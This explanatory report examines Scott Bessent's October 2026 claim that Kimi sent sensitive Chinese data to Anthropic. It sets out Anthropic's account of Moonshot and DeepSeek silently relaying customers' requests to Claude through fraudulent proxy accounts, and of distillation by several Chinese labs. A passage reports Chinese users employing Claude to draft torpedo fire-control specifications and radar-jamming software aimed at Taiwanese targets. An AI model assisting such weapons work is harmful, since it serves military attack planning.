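# Scott Bessent's claim that the Chinese AI model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic

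## What Bessent said in October 2026, and who the parties are

In an interview Axios published on 3 October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese AI model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American AI company. He said the episode had helped show Beijing how powerful AI is, and that he thought China would agree to a system in which each government warns the other when something goes wrong with the technology. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes Kimi, which competes with American models such as Anthropic's Claude. The claim goes back to a report of 10 September 2026 in which Anthropic described how requests from Kimi's users had reached Claude.

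Mike Allen of Axios interviewed Bessent at the Treasury building for *The Axios Show*. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) dates the interview to Friday 2 October. Only part of it covered China and AI. The note that Axios (2026) posted with the extended video lists the Iran war's effect on the cost of living, Bessent's "I am the house" quote and his reputation as a "volatile" Cabinet member, but does not mention Kimi.

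### The words on record

The main English-language record is Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, which Axios published with the video. In the article's only sentence on the Kimi incident, Brown writes that Bessent cited a case of Kimi sending sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and describes it as one development that, in Bessent's words, "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology." Brown quotes Bessent directly only for those last words, so "sensitive Chinese data" is Brown's summary of what he said. A link on Anthropic's name leads to the company's September report, which shows which incident Axios took him to mean.

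Brown quotes Bessent at more length on Chinese models in general. Bessent said of the Chinese, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are." He said many of those models have 80 or 90 per cent of the power of American ones, are "without guardrails" and can be imported anywhere in the world.

The Taiwanese news site Newtalk published a fuller account of the interview's Kimi passage in Chinese, mostly in indirect speech (張, 2026, *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫*). It reports Bessent as saying that Kimi believes it is Claude and sometimes says so, and that all this is now public and open to discussion. He also says that Kimi sends data back, which is very helpful, and that it has sometimes sent Anthropic weapons plans of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to him, this showed the Chinese side that the technology was powerful.

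張 reported weapons plans and Brown reported "sensitive Chinese data", both just before the remark about what the Chinese had realized, so the two reporters are probably rendering the same sentence. If so, Axios printed the milder version, which could cover anything from an unpublished budget to a missile design. Bessent's English wording for "weapons plans" is unconfirmed, because Axios posted the video without a transcript and the Chinese paraphrase could stand for "plans", "designs" or something looser.

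張 also reports Bessent as saying that China had woken up over the past 60 days. Taken literally, this means the awakening began in early August, about five weeks before Anthropic published its report. A round number from a spoken interview is weak evidence, but it and Brown's phrase "one development" both suggest that Bessent had more in mind than the Kimi incident.

Other outlets reported different parts of the interview. *美财长污蔑中国AI模型窃取美国模型* (2026), from the mainland Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), repeated his charge that Chinese firms steal from American models and his line that Kimi will tell you it is Claude, but left out the claim about data going to Anthropic. *Бессент исключил предоставление Китаю доступа к американским технологиям ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, focused on diplomacy. It quoted Bessent, in translation, as wanting "a kind of notification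 process" with China and as saying that the two sides could probably agree on what models should not do. He also said that Chinese access to American AI technology was unlikely.

The Axios interview is the only October appearance in which Bessent is known to have made the claim about Kimi's data.

### The people and companies

Bessent had been speaking for the administration on AI and China since at least the spring. In May, during President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, he said that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). He said they would also set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead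 (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In the same speech, according to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), he described himself as one of the key people responsible for American AI policy and as the lead on economic relations with China. Those two roles explain why a finance minister was negotiating about AI incidents.

Bessent's counterpart in the talks was He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. The two held a call in July to prepare for Xi's state visit to the United States, as Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reported on 30 July. They met in September, shortly before the visit. Bessent told Axios that the September talks covered AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

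The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. K3 matched the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic on some measures, SiliconANGLE reported, and American businesses were already turning to Chinese models because they were good enough and cost far less. Within a week, the administration was accusing Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official, wrote on 22 July that the company had used Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, to develop K3. Bessent wrote the same day that he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist, according to TVB News' *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model* (2026).

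So Bessent was in a dispute with Moonshot when he spoke with Allen. That gave him a reason to describe Kimi's conduct as harshly as he could, though it does not make his claim false.

Anthropic also had a stake, because Moonshot had allegedly stolen from it. Its head of national security described it to a Senate subcommittee as "a leading frontier AI model developer" and the world's fourth most valuable private company in written testimony titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Claude is its main product. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so people there who typed questions into Kimi had no reason to expect their text to reach an American company.

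### Distillation, relaying and open weights

The interview ran together several practices that have different consequences for a user's data.

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. McGuire, answering questions for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the hostile form, in which a company asks a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves the company much of the expense of training.

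Distillation itself is ordinary. McGuire says the leading American laboratories distil their own large models into smaller ones, though their terms of service forbid others to distil their models. The White House made a similar distinction in July. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration treats small-scale or authorized distillation as a normal part of AI development, but calls it theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts or evasive methods of access. Bessent was repeating that position when he told Allen that "industrial-scale distillation" was a polite name for stealing American models.

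*Relaying* means forwarding a customer's request to another company's model without telling the customer, and presenting that model's answer as one's own. The other company therefore receives whatever the customer wrote in the request.

Distillation and relaying send different things to the outside company. A company that distils can write all the questions itself, or have a computer generate them, without sending any customer's text. A company that relays sends the customer's own words and any attached files. It can also keep the answers and train on them later, which combines the two. Distillation with invented questions would not give Anthropic any Chinese secrets, so for sensitive data to reach Anthropic in the way Bessent described, somebody's real material would have had to be sent. In 張's account, Bessent goes straight from distillation to the weapons plans, and a listener could easily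 have taken them for one thing.

His remark that Kimi believes it is Claude has the same ambiguity. The Council on Foreign Relations interview also cites Kimi K3's habit of often identifying itself as Claude to support the distillation charge. A model trained on many of Claude's answers might well pick up the name. But a user of a relaying service would also see the name, simply because Claude wrote the reply. Running a downloaded copy of Kimi offline would distinguish between the two explanations. If the copy still called itself Claude, the cause would have to be its training.

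Such a test is possible because Kimi K3 is an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Bessent called such models "open source" in the Axios interview. He also used the term in his testimony to Congress on 15 September, when he called for more American models of this kind (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Strictly, open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it, which for an AI model would include the training data and code. Most open-weight releases leave those out.

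A person can use Kimi in two ways. One is Moonshot's online service, through the chatbot or through a connection that lets other software call the model. The text then goes to computers that Moonshot controls, and Moonshot decides what happens to it there, including whether its own model or someone else's answers it. The user sees only the reply. The other way is to download the weights and run them on one's own machine. No request then goes to Moonshot or Anthropic, because a file of weights cannot open a network connection unless someone installs software around it that does. (A third company may also host the weights and sell access to them, in which case that company sees the text.) Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, relied on this difference when he told Axios that downloaded Chinese models do not create a "backdoor" to Beijing, since the companies that run them can control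 what the models have access to.

Bessent's worry about powerful models without guardrails, which anyone in the world can import, is about downloaded weights. But the leak he described involves an online service, and it could just as easily have happened if Moonshot had never released any weights.

### The argument in three steps

Put in order, Bessent's case runs as follows:

1. Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.
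2. This showed Beijing how powerful the technology is.
3. Beijing would therefore agree to a notification mechanism, an arrangement by which either government would warn the other of a serious AI incident.

Only the second of the three steps is quoted in Bessent's own English words, and that quotation covers only what the Chinese realized. Brown supplies the link to Kimi. The second step is also the one that most needs explaining. A leak shows that data went where it should not have gone, but none of the printed accounts includes an explanation from Bessent of why it would also show how capable the model was.

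Brown's account of the third step is firmer than the other reports. Brown writes that Bessent thinks Beijing would agree, and it is Brown who connects the idea to step 2, presenting it as a reflection of what Bessent calls China's realization about its own open-source models. In RIA Novosti's version, Bessent speaks of good discussions and says that Washington expects to agree on a channel. The idea was not new in October, although Brown says Bessent "plans to propose" it. Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026) had reported the proposal on 22 September, and Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) had noted a day earlier that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

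Before October, Bessent had given a different reason for China's willingness to talk. Lawder reported that in May Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, and he gave the same reason in New York in June. He was still making this argument in October, when he told Axios, according to International Business Times, that losing the lead would mean losing leverage in negotiations with China. Both explanations may be true, but the older one does not depend on a leak, and Bessent was giving it two months before Kimi K3 existed.

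### Dates, July to November 2026

- **16 July:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.
- **22 July:** Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Bessent raises the possibility of a trade blacklist.
- **30 July:** Axios reports the call between Bessent and He Lifeng.
- **10 September:** Anthropic publishes its report. On the same day China's Commerce Ministry rejects the American charges of distillation.
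- **15 September:** Bessent testifies to Congress on Chinese distillation.
- **16 September:** Bessent says that the United States is open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*.
- **20 September:** Bessent puts the notification mechanism to Chinese officials in New York.
- **Later in September:** Xi Jinping makes his state visit to the United States.
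- **3 October:** Axios publishes the interview.
- **Second week of November:** Bessent describes a US–China dialogue on "super intelligence" in a speech in New York, which ChinaTechNews.com covered in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

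## How Kimi users' data reached Claude, by Anthropic's account

Bessent described an incident from the last part of Anthropic's 10 September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). There, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers, including Moonshot, of distilling Claude without permission, and says it attributes these campaigns to the companies "with high confidence". Most of the report covers other misuse, such as hacking, fraud and surveillance, that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so they do not show how people typically misuse Claude.

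Two days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anthropic had made its own accusation in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is one request to a model and its answer.) The February announcement describes requests that the accused labs had written to draw out particular skills, such as coding, and does not mention Moonshot's customers. In September Anthropic said that Moonshot had also been sending its customers' requests to Claude.

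### The path of one request

When a customer types a question into Kimi and attaches a file, a Kimi model normally produces the answer. According to Anthropic, Moonshot instead forwarded some requests to Claude, along with any attached files. Anthropic does not explain how Moonshot chose these requests.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Moonshot used a network of proxy accounts. Proxy services resell access to American models. They open thousands of accounts under false identities, with fake or stolen payment cards, and also use stolen access keys, which let a program call the model at the key owner's expense. Moonshot's network had 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a question from Beijing would have looked to Anthropic like one from a customer in Singapore.

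The proxy network may have exposed the customer's text to a second company the customer had not chosen, in addition to Anthropic. Anthropic says that proxy operators often save the exchanges that pass through them and sell them to AI developers without the users' knowledge. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts that intermediaries had saved this way. Anthropic does not say who ran Moonshot's network or whether the operator kept copies. The operator could have been an outside business, or Moonshot could have run the network itself, as another Chinese developer, MiniMax, did through a shell company.

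Claude then generated an answer. The vast majority of the relayed requests went to Opus, a Claude model less advanced than Fable. Anthropic does not mention Fable in its account of Moonshot, despite the White House's accusation in July. It says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which sells its models abroad as Z.ai.

Moonshot passed Claude's answer back and displayed it as Kimi's. A customer who liked the reply would have credited Kimi. 林 (2026) concludes in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that anyone testing how good Kimi is must first find out which model produced the answers.

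Finally, Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them to train its own models. It also obtained the reasoning that Claude produces before answering, which Anthropic withholds from users. Anthropic says Chinese labs rerouted their users' requests to get training data. Real requests are probably more useful for training than invented ones because they show what people want from a model. Moonshot may have had other motives, such as giving better answers than Kimi could or coping with a shortage of computing power, but Anthropic does not discuss them.

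### What the figures measure

Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period. It attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot for May to July 2026 as a whole.

The ten-day figure works out to about 30,000 requests a day. Spread over 5,380 accounts, that is between five and six a day per account, which one office worker could easily send. If the accounts carried no other traffic, their volume alone would not have revealed that any of them belonged to the network, which is presumably one reason for using so many accounts.

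The 300,000 relayed requests are equal to about 1.3 per cent of the 23 million exchanges. The remaining exchanges may also include customers' requests, because Anthropic describes the ten-day count as "one instance" of relaying, and the 23 million exchanges cover three months. If Moonshot had relayed requests at the same rate on all 92 days from May to July, the total would have been about 2.8 million, or 12 per cent of the 23 million. It might also have relayed far more than that, or stopped after ten days. Anthropic does not date the ten days, so they might even fall outside the three months.

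The number of people affected is just as uncertain. One instruction to an AI coding program can set off dozens of requests, because the program calls the model again after each step. The 300,000 requests could therefore have come from a very large number of people asking a question or two each, or from a few thousand programmers. It is also unknown what share of Kimi's total traffic these requests made up. 林 points out that this share is needed to judge how far Moonshot relied on Claude to run its service.

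The 23 million exchanges are nearly seven times the 3.4 million that Anthropic reported in February. The two figures don't reliably show how fast Moonshot's activity grew, because the February announcement gives no dates for its count and Anthropic says it has since improved its detection.

### The CCTV archive and the engineer's credentials

Anthropic says the rerouted requests included sensitive information about various Moonshot customers. It describes two examples, but there were presumably others, since it introduces them with "These include".

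One example involves the PLA, but not the weapons plans that, according to 張, Bessent mentioned. A user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA loaded CCTV archive data into what the user thought was Kimi. The data was about one person who was being tracked, and included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, a large city in south-western China. Some of the cameras were outside PLA facilities, and others were outside a major state-owned enterprise and institutes affiliated with the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military and civilian electronics. The user asked whether the person was behaving abnormally.

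The camera locations suggest that someone was worried about a person's movements around defence sites, but Anthropic does not say what the surveillance was for, who the person was, which part of the PLA the user might have belonged to, or what Claude answered. The request alone could still have shown an outsider where some of the cameras were, whom the user was watching, and that someone probably connected with China's armed forces was willing to give such material to a commercial chatbot.

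The other user was an engineer building an internal system for a major state-owned enterprise. In the process, the engineer gave Kimi internal code and live credentials (passwords and access keys that still worked) from several major Chinese companies, including some well-known technology companies. Anyone who obtained the credentials could have tried to use them until the owners changed them.

This leak is more ordinary than the CCTV case. Programmers who ask an AI model to fix code often paste it in without thinking about the passwords it contains. One engineer doing routine work exposed several companies, some of which may have had no dealings with Moonshot. Anthropic does not name the companies or say whether it warned them.

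In the report's introduction, Anthropic writes that in each case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". That intelligence could have been only technical details about the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not say whether it passed on any customer's text or how long it kept that text.

### Whether the customers knew

Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests were going to Anthropic, where a third party could see them.

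Other passages in the same report are harder to reconcile with that admission. Anthropic writes that Moonshot forwarded the requests "silently", that labs did such things without their users' knowledge or permission, and that the engineer had "no way of knowing". If Anthropic cannot rule out that Moonshot gave notice, it cannot be sure of any of this. Perhaps it means only that nothing on the screen showed that Claude had written the answer. A notice could still have appeared in a contract or the terms of service. Anthropic thinks the labs' handling of user data probably broke privacy laws and their own terms of service, which suggests that it looked at the public terms and found nothing that allowed such handling. It might not have seen a private contract between Moonshot and a large business customer.

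Moonshot could settle the question, but it declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the accusations, according to 林.

Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the relayed exchanges, but does not say which ones. The CCTV data and the engineer's passwords may have ended up in the training material for a later Kimi model, or Moonshot may have discarded them.

### DeepSeek's relaying

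Anthropic also accuses another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, of relaying requests, and in this case it explains how DeepSeek chose them. Anthropic says DeepSeek looked for people using its models through outside coding tools, such as OpenCode or Anthropic's own Claude Code, which let a programmer choose which company's model does the work. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified the tool, tagged the users and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. Some programmers who had set Claude Code to use a DeepSeek model may therefore have received Claude's answers instead.

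Three of the DeepSeek cases involved sensitive material:

- An employee of a Chinese technology company used DeepSeek to analyse internal documents, which included the full specifications, organizational structure and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme.
- An IT operator was working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database.
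- Engineers were building a case management system for a city police force in China. It included a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

Anthropic thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware of the relaying, and almost certainly so in the technology company's case. It attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, but does not say how many were relayed customer requests.

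### Replayed conversations and bulk queries

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also develops AI models called MiMo, sent its customers' data to Claude by a different method. Customers asked MiMo questions and got MiMo's answers. Xiaomi saved these conversations and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic calls this *replaying*, and found no sign that Xiaomi used Claude's answers to serve its customers. Anthropic observed more than 400,000 such requests over 20 days in March and April, through more than 1,500 accounts. It suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one MiMo model to attract foreign developers whose conversations it could use. Most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending.

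A customer's words reach Anthropic in either case. The replayed conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of the conversations came through routing services, which connect users to models from many companies and are popular in the United States and Europe. However, Anthropic had no indication that any Americans' data was exposed. Replaying gives a company time to remove names and passwords before it sends anything, since no customer is waiting for a reply, but Xiaomi either did not do this or did it badly.

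Anthropic blurs the difference between replaying and relaying. In its overview, it says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot all fed conversations between users and the labs' own models into Claude, which describes what Xiaomi did but leaves out that Claude was answering some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's customers. The overview also mentions the hundreds of users in a dozen languages without saying whose customers they were, but the detailed cases give those numbers only for Xiaomi. Caixin, a leading Chinese business news outlet, repeated the overview's version of the charge two days later in *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

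Alibaba, the Chinese internet company behind the Qwen models, ran the largest operation. Anthropic attributes to it over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than six times Moonshot's total for the same months. Alibaba used *bulk querying*, the plain form of hostile distillation. At its peak, it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. That is far more than a person would normally type in a day, and about 150 times the daily rate per account in Moonshot's relaying.

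Anthropic describes no leak of customers' data in Alibaba's case. A Reuters story that the American radio station WDEZ republished drew the same contrast between bulk queries and the live customer conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek had routed through Claude. The volume of distillation is therefore a poor measure of how much private data leaked, because a few hundred relayed requests from a customer with sensitive data could reveal more than millions of coding exercises.

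| Company | What it sent to Claude | Which model answered its customers | All exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Customers' live requests, and other requests for distillation | Claude, when Moonshot relayed the request | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Live requests from some users of coding tools, and other requests for distillation | Claude, when DeepSeek relayed the request | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
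| Xiaomi | Saved customer conversations | MiMo | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| Alibaba | Bulk queries | No customer requests described | Over 151 million, May to July |

The totals in the table cover periods of different lengths. Over the periods Anthropic counted, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges per day and Moonshot about 250,000.

The Chinese authorities seem to have cared more about the leaks than about the size of the campaigns. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) points out that Alibaba's much larger campaign is not the focus.

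## How far the evidence supports Bessent's wording

Brown's wording of Bessent's claim about the leak is easier to defend than 張's. Anthropic described two cases that fit "sensitive Chinese data", but none in which weapons plans passed through Kimi. Bessent's other claims, that Kimi identifies itself as Claude and that Chinese companies steal from American models, rest on separate evidence, some of which appeared only after he spoke.

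### "Kimi sent"

Kimi is the name of both a family of models and the chatbot built on them. Anthropic headed its account "Moonshot serves Claude instead of Kimi", and according to it the Kimi model had no part in the relayed requests. Somebody at Moonshot must have arranged the proxy accounts, set up the forwarding and decided to keep the answers. Saying that Kimi sent the data is fair only if "Kimi" means the service rather than the model. Brown wrote that "the model sent" it, which is wrong if Anthropic's account is right.

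The wording matters because Bessent also told Axios about AI agents that escape control. A listener could easily conclude that a Chinese model had sent secrets abroad on its own, which would be far more alarming than a company mishandling its customers' data.

張's version adds another confusion. It has Kimi sending data "back", and 張 inserts "distillation" in brackets as an explanation. But distillation, or training on Claude's answers, would not have sent Anthropic the customers' data, which reached the company through relaying.

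### Sensitive data and weapons plans

The CCTV archive and the engineer's working passwords are sensitive by any ordinary standard, and both came from users in Chinese institutions or companies. That is enough to support Brown's phrase, which does not imply that the material was legally secret, and Anthropic does not say that it was.

Neither case involves a weapon, but a separate part of Anthropic's report, on conventional weapons, describes Chinese military work that reached Claude by another route.

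One user in China had Claude draft the specification for a fire control system, the logic that aims and times a weapon against incoming torpedoes. The user also produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and had Claude criticize each draft as a hostile reviewer. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that wanted to supply the PLA's navy, but could not identify the manufacturer.

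Another user built software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, which had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and Patriot missile batteries. Anthropic linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. In a third case, a self-described defence intelligence writer gathered public information on other countries' microwave weapons and had Claude draft briefings for senior Party, military or security officials.

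The torpedo proposal comes closest to what most people would call PLA weapons plans. But all three users used Claude directly, despite Anthropic's ban on use from China, and Anthropic does not mention Moonshot or Kimi in describing them. The developer of the radar-jamming software connected it to a second model, which Anthropic does not name, on an internal network. Even if that model was Kimi, a copy on the developer's own network would not have passed anything to Anthropic.

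The simplest explanation is that Bessent merged two of the report's findings. It describes Moonshot relaying data from a user with likely PLA ties, and Chinese weapons designers using Claude. Someone recalling the report could combine these into a claim that Kimi relayed PLA weapons plans.

Bessent may also have known more than Anthropic published. Anthropic presented its two Moonshot cases as examples, and it shares some intelligence with the authorities, so a senior official might have heard of others. One of Bessent's remarks counts against this, though not decisively. According to 張's opening paragraph, Bessent said that all of it, including the weapons plans, was public information. In the fuller passage further down, he says this right after the line about Kimi calling itself Claude and before mentioning the weapons plans, so the remark may not cover them. If it does, he was mistaken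 about the plans, because the public evidence does not include any that came through Kimi.

Beijing would also draw different conclusions from the two versions. A weapons designer who opens a Claude account has knowingly given military work to an American company, while the user with the CCTV archive chose a Chinese product and still had the data sent abroad.

### Why Kimi might call itself Claude

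In 观察者网's account of the interview, Bessent said that Kimi thinks it is Claude and will tell you so. A language model has no independent knowledge of who made it. The name it gives comes from its training text or from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation. If neither clearly identifies the model, it produces whatever name its training makes likely.

Kimi could call itself Claude because its developer relays users' questions to Claude or because it was trained on Claude's answers, though a company that relays questions could hide this by instructing Claude to call itself Kimi. A model could also pick up the name without its developer intending it, because developers train on internet text, which now includes a lot of writing by other models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) mentions this last cause and adds that models invent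 some wrong names.

AI models often misidentify themselves. A survey posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, covered 102 models, of which 36 gave another model's name at least once. Kimi K2.5, an earlier model than K3, introduced itself as Claude when the user typed only "hi". But Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one occasion and DeepSeek on another, so a wrong name does not prove that one model was distilled from another.

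*Just Ask* (2026) found a similar pattern among 41 models, 11 of which named the wrong developer. Four said they came from Anthropic, but their actual developers were the American institute AllenAI, China's ByteDance, France's Mistral and the American company Prime Intellect. None of these is among the seven companies that Anthropic accused in September. In *STEMMA* (2026), too, models that misstated their origin mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. People quote and discuss these companies' models most, so a model that has picked up a wrong name has probably picked up one of theirs.

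When a model names itself correctly, that does not rule out distillation either. Phi-4 was openly trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, but it did not have the highest score for identity confusion in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. Its developers had apparently chosen the training data about its identity carefully. A company that wanted to hide distillation could do the same.

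The evidence on Kimi K3 goes beyond anecdotes. In July, the South Korean news site Why Times reported that a researcher named Greenblatt had found K3's tendency to call itself Claude to be statistically significant, meaning that chance was an unlikely explanation. But Moonshot had scheduled the release of K3's weights for 27 July, after that report, so Greenblatt must have tested K3 through an online service. If that service was Moonshot's own, Claude could have written some of the replies.

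A model's writing style is harder to fake than its name, and *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026) tested whether models can identify each other by style. Each of 34 models wrote about 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and other models then tried to name the writer of each text without being told its source. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, each attributed at least 89 per cent of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. By contrast, Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93 per cent of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3.

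K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in March but did not write like Claude, at least according to Fable 5.2. This is another reason to give little weight to a model calling itself Claude. The change in style between K2.6 and K3 is better evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers.

Desai and colleagues raise an obvious objection themselves. K3 came out after Fable 5.2's knowledge ends, in June 2026, so Fable could not have recognized it and may have given a familiar name instead. They found that this explained most of the other open-weight texts that the detectors attributed to Claude, but not those from K3 or a model from Zhipu. All three detectors noted Claude's dry wit in K3's texts, and some also noted Claude's habits of putting spaces around dashes and closing on a quotation. Such traits appeared far less often in earlier Kimi models, and a separate statistical analysis of style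 showed the same shift.

The test makes it likely that K3 learned from Claude. It cannot show how Moonshot obtained Claude's answers, and if the K3 texts came from Moonshot's online service, relaying could again explain some of the resemblance. The test also isn't evidence for or against the leak, since a company can copy a model's style without exposing its customers' data.

### The charge of theft

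Anthropic first publicly accused Moonshot in February, along with DeepSeek and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax. Klein, speaking for Anthropic, told Fox News that "they distilled us at scale". He called the benefit to the Chinese models substantial, but Anthropic could not say exactly how large it was.

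Bessent was more careful in July than in October. On 21 July he told Fox Business that the administration would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for signs of theft, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He said the United States could impose sanctions "if we see" that foreign models were stealing from American companies. A day later, Kratsios accused Moonshot outright of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make K3. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained any of Fable's output.

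Researchers objected at once, and several quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* called the accusation "political" or "reckless". They said officials had not justified it, and argued that taking a model's answers is not intellectual property theft because nobody holds copyright in them. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, disputed the timing. He said Fable became public on 1 July and K3 followed 15 days later, so Moonshot would have had to train a leading model in about two weeks, which he called "Guinness World Record stuff".

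Xian's point is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but it does not rule out a smaller role for Fable. Developers first train a large model for a long time and then refine it, and Klein told Fox News that distillation mainly helps with the refining. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers at that stage.

His starting date of 1 July is also open to question. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic by mid-June, according to Axios (2026). Washington lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards, Zimmermann wrote in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). Why Times describes an 18-day gap in access to closed American models. If Anthropic sold Fable before that gap, 1 July was when the model returned, not when it first became available, and Moonshot might have accessed it earlier.

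The September documents only partly address the complaint about evidence, and they are inconsistent about Fable. According to CyberScoop, the three American security agencies alleged in their 8 September advisory that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies date Moonshot's use of Claude and GPT to mid-2025. If that is right, Moonshot had been collecting answers from American models for about a year before K3, and the 15 days matter only to the allegation about Fable.

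Anthropic's report, published two days later, gives more detail than any official did in July. But it describes campaigns against Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it mentions was Zhipu's. The agencies may have had sources that Anthropic lacked, or they may have counted a small number of Fable queries. So far, Anthropic, which runs Fable, has not publicly backed Kratsios's claim. Desai and colleagues cannot settle it either, because their detectors could recognize Claude's style but almost never identify which recent model had produced a text.

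Anthropic says only that Moonshot used the answers to train its models, without mentioning K3. It is more specific about Alibaba, naming three versions of Qwen that it says the company trained on Claude's output.

The copyright objection is a legal one, so the number of exchanges cannot settle it. "Stealing" may be the wrong word for collecting answers that nobody owns, even if Anthropic's terms forbid it. But someone who opens accounts under false names and pays with stolen cards has committed fraud, regardless of who owns the answers. Anthropic calls Moonshot's accounts fraudulent, though it does not say how Moonshot or its supplier paid for them.

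Bessent's October charge was broader than Kratsios's. Bessent accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation from American models, and named Kimi but not Fable. That charge is much better supported, both by Anthropic's counts and by the change in K3's style. There is also evidence from other companies. Just Security notes that Google reported similar attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, and that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024.

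### How far to trust Anthropic

Everything publicly known about the leak comes from Anthropic, which has the logs of what reached Claude and is therefore well placed to say what the requests contained. In February, it linked accounts to particular companies through matching IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, according to a summary by Particle News.

Anthropic cannot see inside Moonshot's own computers, so its claim that Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers and later trained on them is an inference from the traffic. The inference could still be strong. A chatbot usually resends the earlier part of a conversation with each new message. If a message included Claude's last answer and a follow-up question about it, Anthropic could tell that somebody had read that answer.

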